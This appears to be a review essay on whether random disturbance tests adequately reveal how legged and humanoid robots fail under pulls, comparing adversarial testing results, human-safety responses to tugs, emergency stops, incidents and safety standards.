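The argument for random forces is that a robot trained under enough variety will have practised on something close to whatever it meets. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review, recommends measuring the real robot, then randomising around those measurements, and advises developers to "train for the variability you expect". On this view, a force that needs perfect aim and timing is too unlikely to worry about.

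Many current tests are even simpler. *ADP* (2026) pushes a simulated humanoid in four directions, in steps of 0.5 m/s. *SafeMind* (2026) includes 50 N pushes in a stress test that it describes as covering "rare-event and adversarial disturbances", and reports no failures in 200 episodes. This puts the failure rate under such pushes below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence, but gives little information about a 50 N push aimed and timed to do harm.

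### The odds of drawing the worst pull

Suppose that at each moment one direction of pull would harm the robot most, and that any pull within 20 degrees of it is nearly as bad. These directions form a cone. The share of all directions in space that lie within an angle θ of the worst one is

(1 − cos θ) / 2

A pull in a random direction has a 0.030 probability of falling within 20 degrees of the worst direction. If it takes ten such pulls in a row to topple the robot, and the simulator draws each one independently, the probability that any given ten pulls will do so is 0.030¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

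Longer training hardly improves the chance of meeting the right sequence of pulls. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained each of their controllers for a four-legged robot on about 590 million simulated steps. Even if a new sequence of ten pulls began at every step, the chance of meeting the right one would be less than one in two million.

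Nguyen and colleagues also point out that the chance of drawing the worst disturbance falls exponentially with its number of dimensions. If each of the six numbers that describe their disturbance has to land in the worst tenth of its range, one draw in a million succeeds, compared with one in a thousand for three numbers.

### Why the odds may be better than that

The calculation assumes that only a narrow range of pulls is dangerous, but many different forces may topple a robot. If any pull within 60 degrees of the worst direction is bad enough, 25% of random pulls qualify, and ten in a row qualify about once in a million tries. A training run of 590 million steps would then contain several hundred sequences of ten dangerous pulls. The argument therefore depends on how precise a dangerous pull has to be, which only experiments can establish.

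Real pulls are also correlated in time, since a person hauling a robot to the left will almost certainly still be doing so a hundredth of a second later. If the simulator draws one direction and holds it for all ten steps, the chance of a suitable pull rises back to 3%, and a hundred pulls drawn this way have a 95% chance of including at least one suitable one. Some developers already hold their random forces constant for a time. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) applies up to 25 N along each axis of the torso and redraws the force at intervals of up to 20 seconds.

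A pull that changes direction once is harder to find by chance, but random testing can still find it. If each direction has to be within 20 degrees of the worst direction for that part of the pull, and the change has to come in the right tenth of a stride, about one random attempt in 11,000 succeeds. A simulator that runs thousands of robots at once can make that many attempts quickly.

The argument that random tests can miss dangerous forces is strongest for attacks that need many separate, well-aimed changes of force, but a person with a rope would struggle to carry those out. The most important pulls for judging whether random tests are adequate are those simple enough for a person to produce but rare enough for the tests to miss.

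### A new adversary for each controller

Nguyen and colleagues compared random and learned forces in what they call a bespoke ultimate stress test. They took four finished controllers for a simulated robot dog: the task policy alone, the safety network that had trained against an adversary, the critic filter and the gameplay filter. They kept each controller fixed and trained a new adversary to exploit its weaknesses.

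Every controller was then tested against every adversary in 1,000 games, using the same 1,000 starting states each time. Two further tests used random disturbances. One drew them from the whole permitted range, with forces of up to 50 N, and the other drew them only from the extremes of that range. The table gives the share of games in which the robot did not fall.

| Source of the force | Task policy | Safety network | Critic filter | Gameplay filter |
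|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, whole range | 3% | 88% | 86% | 84% |
| Random, extremes only | 3% | 85% | 86% | 89% |
| Adversary trained against the task policy | 0% | 38% | 34% | 35% |
| Adversary trained against the safety network | 0% | 37% | 37% | 42% |
| Adversary trained against the critic filter | 0% | 44% | 44% | 45% |
| Adversary trained against the gameplay filter | 0% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

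The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games under random forces, in 35% to 45% against adversaries trained on other controllers, and in 3% against the adversary trained on the filter itself. A developer who tested only with random forces would have seen no sign of this weakness. The three safety controllers also performed about equally well under random forces, and their ranking reversed between the two random tests.

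Sampling only extreme disturbances made little difference, so the adversaries' advantage must come mainly from direction and timing. Part of it may come from persistence. If the simulator redraws the random force at every step, the pulls mostly cancel. A steady 50 N pull delivers an impulse of 50 N·s in one second, whereas a hundred randomly directed 50 N pulls, each lasting a hundredth of a second, typically add up to about 5 N·s. Random pulls held for a second or more would be a fairer comparison, but the table doesn't include them.

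An adversary trained to defeat a particular filter can still miss attacks that work much better. With the critic filter, the robot stayed up in 44% of games against the adversary trained to defeat that filter, but in only 10% against the one trained on the gameplay filter. A developer who tested the critic filter only against its own adversary would have overestimated its worst-case safety more than fourfold.

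Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gameplay filter is hard to exploit, so its adversary has to learn attacks that also work on other controllers. This fits the bottom row, where every safety controller has its lowest score. But each controller's lowest score is only an upper limit on its worst-case safety, because another adversary might lower it further. By this measure, the gameplay filter has no advantage over the critic filter, since its lowest score is 3% and the critic filter's is 10%.

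The 3% figure may also overstate the filter's faults. The robot may sometimes have started in a state from which no controller could have prevented a fall under the worst permitted forces, and the scores do not separate these falls from avoidable ones.

### What "worst-case" training achieves

All three safety controllers rely on a network trained against an adversary from the start, yet new adversaries still toppled the robot with forces inside the permitted range. "Worst-case" training therefore means training against the worst forces that a particular adversary found. The convergence theorem that Wang and colleagues proved for MAGICS concerns only a local equilibrium, so it doesn't show that these are the worst forces possible within the permitted range.

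The gap also affects the gameplay filter's decisions while the robot walks, because the filter uses its own learned adversary to predict falls. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against relying on the method alone in a system where failure would be unacceptable.

The table shows that random tests are too easy, but it doesn't compare random with adversarial training, because every safety controller in it trained against an adversary. Other evidence favours adversarial training. In the S40 rope tests, a safety network trained with random disturbances withstood as little as 43 N, while the adversarially trained one withstood at least 100 N from every direction tested. In their SA2RT simulations, Zhang and colleagues gave random and learned disturbances the same limits and found that training on random ones alone was not enough to make a controller robust.

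### Searches by other groups

Deliberately chosen errors in sensor readings can also make a robot fall more often than random ones. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to falsify the readings of a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The attacker had full access to the walking network and concentrated its errors on the readings that mattered most. The robot fell in 4 of 10 episodes on flat ground, 3 of 10 on hills and 3 of 10 on obstacles. With random errors of the same maximum size, it fell once in 30 episodes, on hills. A difference as large as 10 falls against 1 would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006).

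The most detailed search using forces is still *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (ETH Zurich, 2024). It first tested a basic controller walking a simulated ANYmal across flat ground at 0.4 m/s. It used four standard random tests: a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes whose random direction changed every two seconds, and single impacts lasting 0.2 s. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same limit of 100 N per axis made the robot fall every time.

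This result weakens the objection about correlated pulls, because the random tests used sustained forces and still missed the weakness. But the adversary could change its force at every control step, much faster than a person can. In a second experiment, closer to human abilities, the researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. The joysticks controlled both the pushing force and the robot's sideways and turning commands. Each volunteer had five minutes, and three of the 100 succeeded. Their successful attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average.

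An adversary limited to five changes a second, and without access to the joint readings, made the controller fail in 1.38 seconds on average, after about seven choices of force and command. So the controller had weaknesses that even a slow attacker could exploit. The volunteers' results give some support to both sides of the debate over whether random pushes are an adequate test. Most volunteers who tried to topple the robot could not, but three found in a few minutes a kind of failure that the random pushes had never produced.

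The researchers trained another controller under random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. This controller took more force to topple than one trained without random forces, but an adversary with the same 100 N limit still toppled it. Further training against that adversary again raised the force needed to topple the controller.

They also attacked a much more robust controller that had walked robots through underground courses in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The adversary could apply up to 15 N to the feet, change the steering commands, or add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt. Any two of these together could topple the robot, but none could alone. An outside force such as a tug also tends to make the tilt estimate worse, so a test that pulls on a simulated robot but gives it perfect sensor readings may be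 too easy.

However, an unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that a controller is safe. When the researchers scored the adversary on how little reward the walking controller earned, the adversary made the robot walk badly but never toppled it. It caused falls only when the researchers rewarded it directly for them. Each training run also tended to produce an adversary with a single strategy. After the researchers trained the basic controller against pushes to one side, a new adversary toppled the robot with pushes to the other.

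*Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) addresses this narrowness by collecting terrains that make the robot fail in different ways, instead of searching only for the worst one. The same approach could produce a range of dangerous pulls, but the study varied only the terrain.

### Do simulated attacks work on real robots?

An adversary may exploit errors in the simulator instead of weaknesses in the controller, so its attacks need to be tested on hardware. The ETH researchers took an attack on the competition-proven controller, which combined steering commands with errors in the tilt estimate, and replayed it on a real ANYmal. Both the simulated and the real robot toppled when the tilt errors were limited to 3 degrees, but neither did when the limit was 2 degrees. These limits are realistic, since the real robot's tilt estimate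 was at times off by almost 3 degrees even on a flat indoor floor.

They then retrained the controller, with a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. It withstood new attacks with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also pushed the robot. It followed speed commands about as accurately as before, so adversarial training need not make a robot over-cautious if the adversary appears only occasionally.

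Simulated attacks have also worked on other kinds of controller. *Not an Accident* (2026) reproduced simulated failures on a real humanoid for every collision filter it tested, although these involved arm movements around fixed obstacles. But neither study tried a learned sequence of forces on hardware; the ETH researchers left forces out because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. For tugs, the adversarial camp's central claim is therefore still supported only by simulation.

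### Making random training less random

Ovinnikov and colleagues at ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal, still draw disturbances and terrain at random, but they use a critic to predict how dangerous each simulated episode is. Their software stores the random events from these episodes and, 40% of the time, reuses a stored event instead of drawing a new one, favouring those with high predicted danger.

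With this method, the real ANYmal's lower legs struck a 25 cm step in 10.7 of every 100 crossings, compared with 29.0 under a method that favoured conditions in which performance was improving. However, foot scuffs rose from 14.3 to 29.0 per 100 crossings because the critic's measure of danger didn't include them. This method can replay only conditions the simulator has already drawn at random, so it misses any pull that the simulator never draws. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that future versions should actively look for conditions that expose a controller's weaknesses.

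Adding more disturbance to the training doesn't make up for choosing it poorly. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbed a humanoid's joints with torques that depended on its state, and controllers trained this way kept walking on soft ground in every training run. A comparison controller trained with another form of injected disturbance did worse than one trained with only standard randomisation.

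### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful experiment would reproduce learned force attacks on a real robot. Researchers could restrict a simulated adversary to forces that a person can apply with a rope, limit how quickly the force changes, and then have a motorised winch repeat the adversary's pulls. The winch would also deliver an equal number of random pulls within the same limits, each held for a realistic time. If the adversary's pulls toppled the robot in 30% of runs and the random ones in 1%, about 30 runs of each would usually be enough to show the difference. If the two rates were similar, random tests would look adequate for that robot.

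Developers also need records of the forces that act on robots in use. Force estimates like those of Lyu and colleagues could provide these records without extra sensors, although the delay in the estimates would blur short jerks. Developers could then base test pulls on real ones, including the way people change direction, and use the records to set an adversary's limits.

Records could reveal common pulls much more easily than they could rule out rare ones. If a fleet worked a combined 3,000 hours without meeting a particular kind of jerk, its owner could be 95% confident that the jerk happens less than once per 1,000 hours on average. A thousand robots that each work eight hours a day could still meet almost eight such jerks every day.

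## Whether the robot should resist, give way or go down

A taut rope pulls as hard on the person holding it as on the robot, but the definitions of failure used in tug research leave that person out. Nguyen and colleagues count the robot as failing when anything but a foot touches the ground. By this definition, a robot succeeds if it drags a child across the floor without falling, and fails if it kneels to avoid hurting someone. Their operational design domain, the stated conditions within which the robot must stay safe, also limits the force on the robot but not the force the robot may exert on a person.

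The safest response for the robot and the person pulling it depends on who is pulling and why. None of the rope trials tested the situations below, so the numbers given for them are rough calculations.

### A handler steering a robot dog

A handler who tugs on a leash usually wants the robot to stop or turn. If the robot is about to step into a road, resisting the tug is dangerous because the robot stays upright and keeps walking into traffic.

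Resistance alone poses little danger to an adult. In the earlier friction example, a braced 15 kg robot dog started to slide at about 88 N. To pull that hard on a rope held 1 m above the ground, a 70 kg adult has to lean back by Fh/mg, or about 13 cm, which is roughly as far back as the heels reach. If the robot suddenly stops bracing, the rope goes slack and the adult may have to step back quickly to avoid a fall. A safety filter that alternates between bracing and walking could slacken the rope several times during one long tug. A 20 kg child holding the rope at 0.6 m would have to lean back 27 cm to pull as hard, and would probably fall or let go.

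Yielding suits this case best, because the tension stays low and the robot goes where the handler wants. However, if the handler trips and falls backwards, a robot that follows the leash will walk towards them. Going down into a low stance protects the robot and does the handler little harm, but the handler then has a 15 kg robot to drag and could trip over it. Going down makes most sense where the robot should not follow, such as at the top of a staircase.

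### A child hanging on a humanoid's arm

Suppose a 20 kg child hangs from the hand of a 35 kg humanoid, 0.4 m to the side of the robot's centre of mass, and the robot's support ends 0.1 m out on that side. The child's weight exerts a torque of 59 N·m about that edge, and the robot's weight resists with only 34 N·m, so the robot will topple onto the child if it just stands stiffly.

To resist successfully, the robot has to lean at least 7 cm away from the child. If it leans more than 10 cm and the child lets go, it falls to the far side (assuming its support is symmetrical). That leaves a range of 3 cm, which narrows if the child swings.

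An arm that gives way would lower the child to the floor, which is probably the best outcome for both the child and the robot. The spring forces in Lu and colleagues' controller, capped at 15 N, are far too weak to hold up a child. Yielding with the whole body is riskier, because the robot would keep its balance by stepping towards the pull, where the child's feet are likely to be.

A slow crouch would also put the child back on the ground, as long as no part of the child is under the robot. A protective fall could injure the child, because policies such as SafeFall spread the impact over the robot's sturdier parts, and a child holding its arm may be underneath them. The energy released in a fall grows quickly with the robot's size. If a humanoid topples like a uniform pole, it releases mgL/2, where L is its height. That is about 220 J for the 1.3 m G1. Unitree's standard H2 is about 1.8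 m tall and weighs 70 kg, according to 观察者网's Chinese news report *刚发布一天，宇树机器人空翻表演甩断腿* (2026), so it would release about 620 J.

### Clothing caught in a moving joint

The robot can also pull on a person's clothing. If a sleeve winds around a knee joint, the walking controller detects that the joint is lagging behind its target and drives the motor harder. At 23.5 N·m, the torque limit in Li and colleagues' work on the Go2, the motor can pull on cloth wound at a radius of 3 cm with a force of about 780 N.

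At first, friction with the floor limits the tension in the sleeve, as it does with a rope, because a light robot slides towards the person. Once the sleeve has drawn the person's arm against the robot's leg, the arm and leg press against each other, and only the motor limits the force.

Resisting therefore tightens the cloth. Following the pull removes the slack between person and robot but does not free the sleeve. Crouching may be worse still, because it pulls the person down and folds the knees, which can close the gap where the cloth is trapped. To free the person, the joint holding the cloth needs to stop and turn back freely while the other joints hold the robot up. A humanoid can do this with an elbow, and a robot dog can perhaps do so with one leg if it first shifts its weight onto the other three. A humanoid that lets a knee go limp will probably fall with the person still attached.

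### Why an emergency stop can drop the robot

The usual emergency stop cuts power to the motors, which works for a machine that stays upright without power, but a walking robot's legs fold. ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a safety standard for such robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". A body in free fall drops half a metre in about a third of a second, so a person beside the robot has hardly any time to move.

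Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, describes in *Built for the Real World* how it added a safety controller outside the robot. When communication with that controller failed, the robot fell, "creating new risks not previously accounted for". Agility then put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and only then removes power. Digit's motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

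A controlled stop depends on a working balance controller. If the controller is malfunctioning, the stop keeps a faulty robot powered for longer. A trapped sleeve may wind in further while the robot settles, and somebody who keeps pulling may prevent it from settling. Agility Robotics did not consider these measures enough to protect people, and kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

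### The robots that thrashed on a tether

In May 2025 a video showed a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing while it hung from a test frame in a Chinese factory. Heise's *Malfunction* reports that engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. The frame was carrying the robot's weight, so they could cut the power without dropping it.

The cause remains unconfirmed. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* suggests that a tether at the head may have made the robot register a loss of balance and correct for it violently. In July 2025, an H1 owned by the robot-fighting company REK thrashed in a similar way. VnExpress' *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* quotes its operator, Cix Liv, who blamed human error: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". Futurism notes that the clip may have been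 a publicity stunt.

The tether explanation is plausible for the May case, because the G1 that Dong and colleagues hung from a rope reacted similarly. But Liv's account is evidence only about the July robot. Nobody was pulling on the robot in either incident, but a strong upward pull, or several people lifting a robot, could also take its feet off the floor. The danger then comes from its limbs rather than from a fall. Software that checks whether the feet carry any weight could stop the limbs, since a hanging robot has no balance to keep.

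Falls without any outside force can also endanger bystanders. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Unitree's new H2-X humanoid failed a side flip at a show in Hangzhou on 22 October 2026 and lost part of a leg. According to 观察者网, Unitree tells users in its launch video to stay at least 2 to 3 m away, but anyone who pulls on the robot by hand is much closer.

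### What standards require

ISO's standard for robots that must balance actively, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. In June 2026 ISO listed it at stage 30.20, when a committee reviews the text. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so publication is likely around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version on which work began in January 2026.

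The draft would leave out much of what this section has described. It applies to workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, so it would cover a factory worker's trapped sleeve but not a child in a shop. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, which might rule out a robot dog that a handler steers by leash, even in a factory. Within its scope, the draft covers misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, which would seem to include people pulling on a robot.

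The child's case falls instead under ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for service robots outside industry. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), had not been published by April 2026. The updated standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach.

ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on contact force for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Lu and colleagues used this specification to check their humanoid's arm forces. Humanoid Liability's *ISO 25785 humanoid safety standards*, an unsigned web page, reports that ISO has moved the specification into ISO 10218-2:2025 and that its limits are informing the new draft. ISO's own summary of the draft gives no force limits.

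Such limits set how hard a robot may press against or strike a person, so they do not directly cover leash tension. They would apply to a robot that falls on somebody, but a humanoid could hardly meet them. Even the softened falls in the SafeFall simulations had a peak contact force of 1,279 N, far above any limit based on pain.

No published standard appears to require a push or pull test. In July 2026 ISO published a standard for measuring how well legged robots move (ISO, *Robotics*, 2026). *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (吴, 2026) describes assessments on stairs, slopes and obstacles but doesn't mention outside forces. The British standards body's page for the same document (BSI, *Robotics. Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots*) says the standard is "not intended for the verification or validation of safety requirements".

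ASTM's draft disturbance test comes closest, but it was still in development in August 2026, according to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*. Weng, who leads the work, defines its goal as "walking without falling-over" in Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* (2023). A test with that goal would measure the robot's balance but not what happens to the person.

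China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a newspaper interview with one of the drafters. The article covers requirements for sensing, walking and grasping but mentions no push or pull test.

The speed limit makes collisions gentler but does little to soften falls. A 70 kg humanoid walking at 0.5 m/s has about 9 J of kinetic energy, roughly a seventieth of what it releases when it topples. The limit could also make it harder for the robot to give way when pulled. It is about half an adult's strolling speed, so a robot that obeys it cannot keep up with someone leading it at a normal pace, and the leash goes taut.

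Research has not filled these gaps either. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most focus on physical safety, while safety standards lag behind the technology.

### Going down before anyone pulls

In September 2026 Agility unveiled the Digit 5, a humanoid that reacts to people before they touch it, avoiding the choice between resisting and yielding. It uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, then moves out of the way, stops or sits down, depending on what kind of human presence it detects. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, but Agility designed this one to work without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility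 Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

A robot that is already low has less far to fall and, by the tipping formula, is harder to pull over. If it sits down early, it also does not have to interpret a pull while losing its balance.

The robot needs enough warning to sit down. If sitting takes two seconds and a person approaches at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to start when the person is 3 m away, which is difficult at a blind corner. Sitting also doesn't help a handler who wants the robot to follow. Somebody can still grab a seated robot or catch a sleeve in its arm, and neither account describes what the Digit 5 does then. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines.

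### Measuring the pull at the person's end

The most useful missing evidence is how each response affects the person. Much of the equipment needed to measure this with a leash already exists. Nguyen and colleagues used a dynamometer to rate the robot, but because a light rope has almost the same tension at both ends, it also measured the pull on the researcher's hands. Researchers could use the same kind of record to measure how abruptly the tension rises and drops, and add force plates under the handler's feet to detect when a change makes the handler stumble. They could then run a bracing, a yielding and a crouching controller on one robot under the same commands, and count how often the robot and the handler lose their balance.

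A 20 kg dummy with force sensors can stand in for a child hanging from the robot's arm, and should be released at different moments. The test should record where the robot puts its feet and what it lands on if it falls, since falling onto the dummy is much more serious than falling away from it. To simulate clothing caught in a joint, a strip of fabric tied to a dummy arm is enough. The important measurements are the peak force on the arm and how far the joint keeps turning after a power cut, a controlled stop or the release of that joint alone.

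The robot would also have to recognise which case it is in. A force estimator would register much the same pull on the hand from a 20 kg child as from a 20 kg box, so the robot probably needs a camera as well. Mistaking a child for a box is the worse error, because the robot may lean back and keep walking, whereas the opposite mistake only makes it put a box down unnecessarily. Trials should therefore report how often each mistake occurs and the forces that follow.

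Operating records could show how often people pull on robots. Agility's robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal, but the earlier models worked behind barriers, so their records reveal little about this. Records from the Digit 5 could be more useful if its operators log every contact with a person, including those that don't end in a fall.
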